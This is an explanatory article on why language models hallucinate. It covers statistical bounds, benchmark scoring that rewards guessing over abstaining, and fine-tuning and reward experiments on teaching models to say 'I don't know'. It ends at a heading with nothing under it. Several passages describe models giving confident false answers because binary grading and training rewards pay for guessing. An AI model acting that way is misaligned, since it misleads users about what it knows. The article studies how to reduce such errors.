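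Spelling and grammar are different because they follow patterns. A model that has read enough English can reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" even if it has never seen that sentence, so err_iiv is low and the bound permits a low error rate. Country capitals don't follow a rule, but they appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

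A model can also fail on a pattern because it is the wrong kind of model. Older programs called trigram models predicted each word using only the previous two. In both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the last two words are "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction whether the right ending is "her mind" or "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues put mistakes in counting letters in this category too.

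Invented references to books and articles have been among the most notorious hallucinations, but they are harder to explain. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear many times in training data, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that models don't have to invent references for statistical reasons alone, and suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. If so, the training data contained the fact but the model didn't retain it reliably. The result would count as guessing under Schulman's division, but looking up the title in a database built from the same training data could prevent it.

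*Paper close reading*, a commentary on the abstract and introduction of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggests that the paper's reduction to classification may be trivial, since a cut-off turns any set of probabilities into a classifier. It also questions whether random facts are the main cause of hallucination, and whether the argument confuses errors that no model could avoid with errors that a better model would not make. The proof is indeed short. The later parts of the paper answer some of the last objection by treating arbitrary facts and poor models separately. The doubt about random facts is stronger, because the theorem gives the error rate for one kind of fact but doesn't measure how many real hallucinations involve that kind.

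The commentary adds that a model may have learned the right answer but give a different one because its graders reward that one. The bound covers all wrong answers, but the singleton argument explains only those that come from a missing fact.

### Does this make hallucination inevitable?

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. Neither contradicts the bound, because both are badly calibrated to ordinary text.

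In the birthday example, suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and abstains on the other 20%, although its training text always gave a date. When used to judge whether dates are correct, it wrongly rejects the true dates it doesn't know, so err_iiv is 0.10. All of its answers lie above the cut-off, compared with 80% of the answers in real text, so δ is 0.20. The bound is therefore 0.20 − 2/364 − 0.20, which is slightly below zero, so it allows a model with no errors.

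This model is miscalibrated only as a predictor of text. It is perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, because it gives a date only when it is sure and is then always right. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread on this point, and Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. The result applies to base models, which have had only pretraining, and later training can move a model away from the frequencies in its training text. *Paper close reading* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both replied that they didn't know when given the birthday prompt that DeepSeek-V3 had failed.

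Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under assumptions like those of Kalai and Vempala, they prove that almost all of this probability is expected to fall on falsehoods. This holds whether the model spreads the probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrates it on one, which is probably false. More training data doesn't help as long as the model still gives probability to unseen statements. A model could avoid these errors by repeating only what it has read and otherwise abstaining, provided its training data includes "I don't know".

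This result depends heavily on the assumption that a model cannot tell unseen true statements from unseen false ones. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where most true statements a model writes may be new. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But they counted an output as a hallucination if it didn't read like a review, regardless of whether it was true, so their experiment doesn't settle how far the result extends. They also suggest that feedback on truth could let a model innovate with fewer hallucinations.

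In 2024, Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to make a separate argument for inevitability. They argued that for any language model there is some possible world in which it gives infinitely many wrong answers. Their proof constructs that world by making the right answer to question after question differ from the model's. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that not every error is a hallucination and that a model could avoid many of these errors by replying "I don't know". Despite its title, it argues more narrowly that any system that generalises from past experience will sometimes be wrong in a world that can always produce something new.

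*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that the probability of errors matters more than their number. A model that fails on one question of every length above 10,000 words would make infinitely many errors, but hardly anyone would see one. The paper proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. This refutes the claim of an inherent limit, but it doesn't offer much practical reassurance because the paper doesn't show that anyone could collect that data.

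### Breadth and validity

A model that abstains from saying anything it hasn't read can't produce much that is new. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this tradeoff in 2024 using a game. An algorithm receives examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of strings, and is given a list of languages that includes the unknown one. It must keep producing new strings, and it succeeds if, after some point, all of them belong to the language.

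If the examples so far are 8, 16 and 32, for instance, the language might be the multiples of 2, of 4 or of 8. Writing only multiples of 8 is safe in all three cases but may leave out most of the language. Writing 6 as well would include more of the language if it is the multiples of 2, but would be wrong in the other two cases. More examples would eventually show which of the three is correct, but for some lists of possible languages, no number of examples is enough.

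Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always learn to generate valid strings, even when it can't identify the language. But as *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains, their method keeps narrowing the set it generates from, so it may cover only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether that loss was necessary. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that it is for many lists of candidate languages, because a model that generates with breadth must also produce invalid strings. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found the same conflict under every formal definition of breadth in the earlier work.

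Tolerating more hallucination doesn't always increase a model's breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list for which no amount of hallucination does so. A developer who accepts more falsehoods therefore can't count on getting a more versatile model.

These theorems are less discouraging for chatbots than they may seem, because the algorithm they describe must produce a string at every turn and cannot answer "I don't know". It also sees only valid examples and gets no feedback on which of its own strings were wrong. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* leaves open what further information would allow both breadth and validity. Later training does give models feedback on their errors, though not on every fact they might state.

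### Is every answer a guess?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues more broadly, from the same facts about pretraining, that what needs explaining is why models ever stop hallucinating. He compares a model to a pupil who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico. He estimates that about one American in 10,000 is called John Smith, so writing "John Smith" has a small chance of earning a point, while a blank earns nothing. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to do this, but embarrassment doesn't hold a model back. Over trillions of tokens even wild guesses are sometimes right, so the model learns to guess every time. Alexander's explanation for why models stop hallucinating is that companies train them out of it after pretraining.

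He had planned to call such answers lies but dropped the word after friends objected. "John Smith" is the model's best guess, so it isn't withholding a better answer. Kalai and Vempala expect that even a superintelligent model would hallucinate if its only goal were to predict text.

Alexander's claim that pretraining doesn't punish wrong guesses is too simple. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that a date is a single token and that the model hasn't learned a person's birthday. If it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, its penalty is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it puts 90% on one date and spreads the rest evenly over the others, its average penalty is about 8.2, because that date is nearly always wrong. Pretraining therefore discourages a confident guess. But if the text always gives a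 date, putting 90% on "I don't know" and spreading the rest evenly over the dates also gives a penalty of about 8.2. The average penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on dates and spreads it evenly. Those probabilities show that the birthday is uncertain. The false confidence appears when the program picks one date and prints it without them.

The calculation also shows that "guess" has two meanings here. In the first sense, every token a model writes is a guess about what comes next in the text. Alexander is right that all hallucinations are guesses in this sense, but so are true answers. In the second sense, a guess is about the world, and the model makes one only when it lacks the fact. The invented birthday is a guess in both senses, while the Beethoven answer is a guess only about the text. Schulman's division still holds in the second sense, which is also the one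 that matters for fixing hallucinations.

The pattern-completion explanation still holds in a weaker form, because the statistical argument itself relies on pattern completion. A missing fact makes a date likely to be wrong, but the model writes a date at all because dates are what follow such questions. Kalai and Vempala remark that a completion such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely if the training text has no such retractions. The leading example in the later paper also fits this explanation. In *Paper close reading*, DeepSeek's current model again gave three false birthdays in response to the original prompt, but it answered that it didn't know when the prompt offered that option.

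One way to classify an error is to check whether the model's answer changes when it is allowed to abstain. By that test, that error was pattern completion, although the model also lacked the fact. Evaluations that give no credit for abstaining help keep models answering instead of abstaining.

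## The scoring argument: why guessing pays

After pretraining, a model will write a date for a birthday it never learned, but later training could teach it to abstain. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, coauthor Santosh Vempala said that later training could in principle eliminate hallucinations. The group argues that it hasn't because developers judge models by tests with binary grading, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

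### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Let p be the probability that a model's best answer is right. Under binary grading, its expected score (its average over many such questions) is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers scores about one point on average. A model that abstains on all of them scores zero and ranks lower, even though the guessing model gave about 364 wrong answers.

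Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, as long as some specific answer would earn the point. The probabilities that each answer is right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance of earning the point. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

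In June 2025 they checked ten influential benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine had binary grading, including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which another language model marks replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some hallucinations, so "I don't know" may score below a reply containing false claims. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how badly calibrated each model is, but its main score is accuracy. Later researchers who wanted a penalty for errors on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam had to add it themselves.

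### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Some exams for people, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have taken marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models, with a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

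p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its probability of being right is above the threshold. The table shows the calculation for a question where the model is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
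|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but that is a slip, since the formula gives 3.

In OpenAI's September 2025 post announcing the paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much the scoring rule can matter. The last three rows of this table are calculated from their percentages.

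| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini outscores GPT-5-thinking-mini. It got two more questions right and 49 more wrong, so any penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04 points, per wrong answer reverses the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that abstained on every question would have outscored both. Both models have since been superseded, and the comparison only illustrates the arithmetic. It is also a little unfair to both, because their prompts did not mention a penalty.

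### Open-rubric tests

Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state its threshold, so that one model can adjust to each threshold and do well at all of them. They call this behavioural calibration, and testers can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across thresholds. If the threshold is hidden, no single model can be best, because a model that guesses freely scores well when the penalty for errors is small but loses to a more cautious model when the penalty is large.

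They also want this rule in the benchmarks that developers already use, since another specialised hallucination test would have little influence. They compare hallucination with some models' former habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One new test could discourage that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's other scores, whereas abstaining lowers its score on every test with binary grading.

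Kalai and colleagues call tests with a stated rule "open-rubric" evaluations in the version they published in *Nature* in 2026. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, that version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. These scores lead to the same choice as before, because they are the earlier scores multiplied by (1 − t), with t added, but they are easier to explain. Answering the 60% question has an expected score of 0.6 at every threshold, while abstaining earns the threshold itself, which is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9.

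Moon reports that in the *Nature* case study, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still answered so many questions wrong that they scored worse than they would have by abstaining on everything.

Moon then tried the same wording on 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that they didn't follow the threshold even roughly. Average abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a stricter threshold shouldn't reduce abstention. On 40% of the questions, one version declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one.

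Other wording changes had far more effect. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. With that line, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A different line, which permitted abstention without mentioning any threshold, produced 55% abstention. The models were mostly responding to the offer of a particular reply, though a tester who saw only the 91% might conclude that they were following a strict rule.

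Larger models can also guess despite a stated penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models school mathematics, medical and science questions, with stated penalties of between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the answer has a more than 99% chance of being right. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' earlier experiment on hard exams had much the same result.

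The questions may explain why the *Nature* models were more responsive. Moon compared the open models with the *Nature* models on SimpleQA Verified, which has short factual questions instead of exam problems. The scoring may also matter. The *Nature* rule rewards abstaining, which Zong and colleagues found more effective than penalising errors. Moon suspects that models respond to whether abstaining is rewarded at all, not to the size of the reward, because changing the size had so little effect on the open models.

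### Benchmarks and training rewards

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers compete on leaderboards and so have a reason to build models that guess. They concede in OpenAI's post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A benchmark score is not usually the reward in training, so it can't teach a model to guess the way a reward can.

Mohamadi and colleagues point to a more direct cause, the reward used in training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers normally gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the scoring argument applies to training itself. They add that training on human preferences can treat an abstention as unhelpful. If they are right, developers would have to change the rewards even if the leaderboards changed. Mohamadi and colleagues added a penalty for errors to the reward, which reduced wrong answers.

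The SimpleQA comparison suggests that developers can resist the pressure from leaderboards. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions while nearly all leading benchmarks used binary grading, and its accuracy was only two points below o4-mini's. Binary benchmarks may help explain why guessing is common, but they don't force developers to release a model that guesses almost every time.

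### When a model misjudges its confidence

A stated threshold is of little use if a model can't estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95% confident in every answer will answer everything at a threshold of 90%, however often it is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a variant of this scoring rule, warns that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately.

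Kalai and colleagues reply that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to produce the right answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori. The task is harder for a model that has learned some Māori, because it has to determine whether it has learned enough to answer.

There is good evidence that some models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence, after a statistical correction, predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other measures tried. Without being given a threshold, GPT-4o behaved as if it had one near 77% confidence, the level at which it abstained half the time. Stating a threshold seems to change a model's tendency to abstain only partly. In an experiment that Moon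 cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the stated threshold was 10%.

A model may also fail at the simpler step of comparing its confidence with the threshold. Moon tested this by showing the open models one of their own answers, stating the probability that it was right, and asking whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Some partly relied on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't isolate the comparison perfectly. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But without a stated probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased these two models' abstention by only about 3 points.

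An outside program can make the comparison instead. Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. With penalties of 10 or more, and scores scaled to allow for the size of the penalty, this raised GPT-5 mini's average from −0.54 to −0.09. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information about its errors that it had not used when deciding whether to answer. But abstaining on everything would have scored 0, so its stated confidence must still have been too high on the questions it answered.

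Moon's program first corrected the models' confidence using questions with known answers. It then answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should: 46% at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it scored clearly higher than the models' own decisions about when to answer, and at the higher thresholds the scores were similar. The correction didn't work reliably on new material. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects, the program scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by abstaining on every question. A confidence threshold can work, but it may need a new correction for each kind of question.

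### When a guess is useful

Users may prefer a guess to "I don't know". Someone trying to remember the name of a film can recognise the right one, and a programmer can test a suggested fix. A wrong answer does them little harm in these cases. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty for wrong answers of perhaps 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, and note that checking an answer can take anything from milliseconds to hours.

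The proposal allows for this, because a test can set the threshold at 0 and ask for a best guess. Choosing the other thresholds is harder. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the user and the task, so they settle for thresholds they admit are arbitrary.

They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. A model that is unsure of a birthday could answer "sometime in autumn", or give a date and label it as a guess. Users might find either reply more helpful than an abstention and much less misleading than a bare date. A test with only three categories cannot score these replies properly, so it could train models to abstain when a hedged answer would be better.

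### Scoring well by abstaining

Under the *Nature* rule, a model that abstains on everything scores 0.9 at a threshold of 0.9. All four frontier models in the case study scored less than that, so a developer could have ranked first with a model that never answers. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with their largest penalty, 20 points, it always abstained.

Using several thresholds makes this harder, because a model that never answers scores 0 when the threshold is 0. High thresholds alone are poor at distinguishing a good model from one that never answers. When Moon forced the open models to answer everything, they were right on just under half the questions on average. Even if they had answered only the questions they got right and abstained on the rest, they would have beaten constant abstention by only 0.05 at a threshold of 0.9, compared with 0.24 at 0.5. The penalty version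 of the rule keeps that lead at about 0.47 whatever the threshold, but at 0.9 a single error cancels the points from nine right answers.

Graders also have to decide what counts as an abstention. In Moon's main test, 12.7% of replies explicitly abstained in the first sentence, and the language model used as the grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions based on later text. A model could in principle learn to earn credit with vague replies. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer, since a model can do well on one of these measures and fail on another.

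### Which hallucinations the argument explains

The scoring argument fits the novelist's birth month best. The model had only a slight preference for March, but under binary grading even a slight chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. The argument also applies to the village library, where pretraining produces the habit of answering with a date and binary rewards in later training do not discourage it. The statistical argument about rare facts, not the scoring argument, addresses why the model lacked the fact in each case.

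The scoring argument explains little about how models handle false premises. The proof that abstaining is never the best strategy assumes that some specific answer earns the point, and for the Beethoven question that answer is that the Ninth does have a choir. A binary grader could give full marks for that correction and none for an essay on instrumental music, which would reward models for correcting the premise. If tests contain few questions of this kind, models get little practice in making such corrections, and a penalty for errors wouldn't change which questions the tests include.

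Binary grading also doesn't reward snowballing. Once GPT-4 had wrongly answered that 9,677 isn't prime, it had lost the point, and inventing the factors 13 and 745 couldn't win it back. Retracting the "No" and finishing with "Yes" might have, if the grader marked only the final answer. A grader that ignores the explanation neither penalizes nor rewards false statements in it.

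## Training experiments: whether fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

Fine-tuning changes a model directly, whereas benchmarks encourage guessing only through the choices developers make. In 2023 Schulman argued that the most common form of fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, teaches it to guess even when every answer it imitates is correct.

### How a correct answer can teach guessing

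Schulman contrasted his *Star Wars* question with a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, to which the answer is "Solo". If the model's pretraining data didn't mention that film, nothing in its stored knowledge leads to "Solo", but fine-tuning still trains it to give that answer.

Goldberg explains that this can have two results. The model may memorise this one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn something more general, such as answering a question about a film with a plausible title. Trainers want fine-tuning to generalise, but here that means the model learns to make things up.

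Trainers can't simply leave such examples out, because they don't know which facts the model has already learned. The same problem arises when one model is trained on another's answers. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has learned facts that they haven't. Goldberg added that they might also learn to decline questions they could have answered, because ChatGPT had declined them.

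Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it doesn't require trainers to know what the model knows. A few invented answers will be right by luck and earn a reward, but most will be wrong, so over time the model should learn to rely on what it knows. It will learn to abstain only if a wrong answer scores worse than "I don't know".

One commenter under Goldberg's essay argued that fine-tuning also changes the model's stored knowledge. If so, training on "Solo" may only teach the model that film's title, and it remains unclear what happens to its answers about other films.

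The other objection concerned InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT. In a figure from the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the fine-tuned version hallucinated less than both the pretrained model and the version with reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that the figure combined models of several sizes, and that fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning only in the largest, by a small margin. The figure also measured hallucination on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, while Goldberg's argument covers only questions a model must answer from its own knowledge. The figure was therefore weak evidence against the argument, but there was little direct evidence for it at that point either.

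### Fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

To test the argument, researchers first needed to find out what a model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, simple factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question using ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they took the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions.

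They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped. A simple formula described the pattern well:

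accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned),

where both quantities are shares of the whole training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much damage as learning a known one did good. The damage also spread to kinds of question that the training set didn't include, though it was smaller there.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from unfamiliar examples. Before fine-tuning, they asked Llama 2 7B each trivia question 12 times and measured how unfamiliar the question was by the number of wrong answers. They expected that fine-tuning on questions the model had no useful knowledge about would teach it only what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like, and that it would then give that kind of answer to any new question it couldn't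 answer.

A multiple-choice experiment supported this. The training answers to familiar questions were evenly split among A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the fine-tuned model tended to choose the correct letter when the subject was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its answers moved towards an even split between B and C.

Kang and colleagues compared three training sets for the trivia questions. When every example had the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" instead, the model abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. The third set had as many "I don't know" answers but assigned them to questions at random, and the model trained on it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.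 This supports Schulman's point that examples of abstention teach a model when to abstain only if they match the gaps in its own knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on a training set that was half known and half unknown. The figures here are calculated from their results at the best stopping point.

| Per 100 test questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | 43 | 57 | 0 |
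| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36 | 22 | 41 |

Training on the relabelled examples removed about 35 wrong answers, but also 7 right ones. Trainers can therefore partly determine what a model has learned by asking it each question many times, at least when each question has one short answer that a program can check.

### Guessing or forgetting?

These results don't fully confirm Schulman's explanation. Schulman predicted that a model would invent answers to questions it can't answer. But when Gekhman and colleagues trained their model only on unknown facts for 50 passes, its accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly every time fell to 56%, from 96% at the best stopping point. The model may have been losing access to old facts while learning new ones.

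In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and compared the two explanations. They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known well before the training. In the smallest model, accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training set contained only known facts.

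Kaplan and colleagues then taught models invented facts about subjects with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If models forgot old facts because they had learned to answer regardless of knowledge, both kinds of subject should have caused forgetting. The realistic names caused more forgetting as the number of new facts grew, but the codes caused almost none, even with a million facts. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. They also added a training penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself. This cut the forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

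This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly, so they didn't measure how it handled facts it had never learned. A model might also learn to invent answers about codes without doing the same for ordinary names.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, had better control over what their models knew because they invented people for the models to learn about. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. The researchers gave a model further pretraining on some of these people, then fine-tuned it on one attribute, such as the subject, of others it had not seen. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people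 it had already learned about. Its accuracy on other attributes and on real-world questions fell by less.

Including a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy, even though the test questions were about other people. The model had probably kept many of the facts it seemed to have forgotten, since a few unrelated examples could hardly have retaught them. If so, those errors were closer to pattern completion than to guessing under incomplete knowledge, because the model still held the right answer.

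### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can give separate scores to right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Goldberg suggested a high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. Answering then has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above

(reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer),

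which is the confidence threshold written in terms of rewards.

Suppose a user asks when a village lost its railway station, and the model's best answer, 1964, has a 40% chance of being right. Whether the model should give that answer depends only on the reward values.

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Expected reward for "1964" | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% | Answer |
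| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 50% | Abstain |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 | 25% | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.2 | 75% | Abstain |

Kang and colleagues tested two sets of rewards in 2024. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took off 3 for a wrong one. The first set also took off 3 points for abstaining, so guessing scored better on average whenever the model had any chance of being right. With these rewards, the model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. The second set gave 0 points for abstaining, so guessing scored better on average only when the chance of being right was above 60%. With these rewards, the model increasingly abstained as questions became less familiar.

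*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to newer models, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. For each question, the training program sampled a group of answers and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. If six of eight answers are wrong and two are abstentions, the average is −0.75, so training favours abstaining. If most of the answers are right, the average is above zero, so training discourages abstaining. A two-way reward gives −1 to both errors and abstentions, so it provides no reason to abstain.

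Llama 3.1 8B was trained on one set of factual questions and tested on that set and three others. The table shows the average results when the model had no documents to consult. The remaining responses, neither right nor wrong, are abstentions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
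| Imitating correct answers, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Imitating the model's own successful reasoning, or its abstentions on unknown facts | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training the model to imitate correct answers eliminated abstention, as Schulman had predicted. The loss of right answers may have another cause. The same kind of fine-tuning cut accuracy on school mathematics from 83% to 16%, which suggests that the model had also stopped working through problems before answering.

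The two-way reward also eliminated abstention, so reinforcement learning alone does not teach a model to abstain. With the three-way reward, the model abstained about as often as the one that had imitated "I don't know", but it gave many more right answers and many fewer wrong ones, so it was much better at choosing when to abstain. On the mathematics problems, it abstained 3% of the time and got 85% right, while the model that had imitated "I don't know" abstained on 91% of the problems, most of which it could have solved before that training.

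As the formula predicts, models abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher. On the original question set, this time with documents to consult, abstention was 15% with a reward of −0.5, 24% with 0 and 34% with 0.5. Wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%, and right answers from 58% to 57% and then 51%. Wei and colleagues judge the neutral reward of 0 best, but their main measure is right answers minus wrong ones, which is what that reward trains the model to maximize. A medical service might reasonably prefer the model trained with a reward of 0.5, because it gave the fewest wrong answers.

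### Rewards for accurate confidence

Three-way rewards build one threshold into the model, although users may want different ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer along with its confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to measure the accuracy of stated probabilities. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

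*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The average score is highest when *q* equals *p*, at *p*². If the railway answer has a 40% chance of being right, stating 40% confidence scores 0.16 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.09. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer. It gains nothing from deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

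Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that came with paragraphs of text, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. Accuracy was 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with a reward based only on correctness. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points with the new reward and 37 with the correctness-only reward. On six other question sets, the gap was 21 points with the new reward, 46 with the correctness-only reward, and 40 for the original model.

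The error rate hardly changed. The model still got 38% of the questions wrong on its original task, and it didn't abstain on any of them as part of this training. However, a user or program can now reject answers with low confidence, using whatever threshold suits the task. The 21-point gap on unfamiliar tasks is still large enough to cause bad decisions. *RL-ARC*, a follow-up from October 2026, uses the same reward but takes confidence from the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and is designed to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

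### Did training for reasoning increase hallucination?

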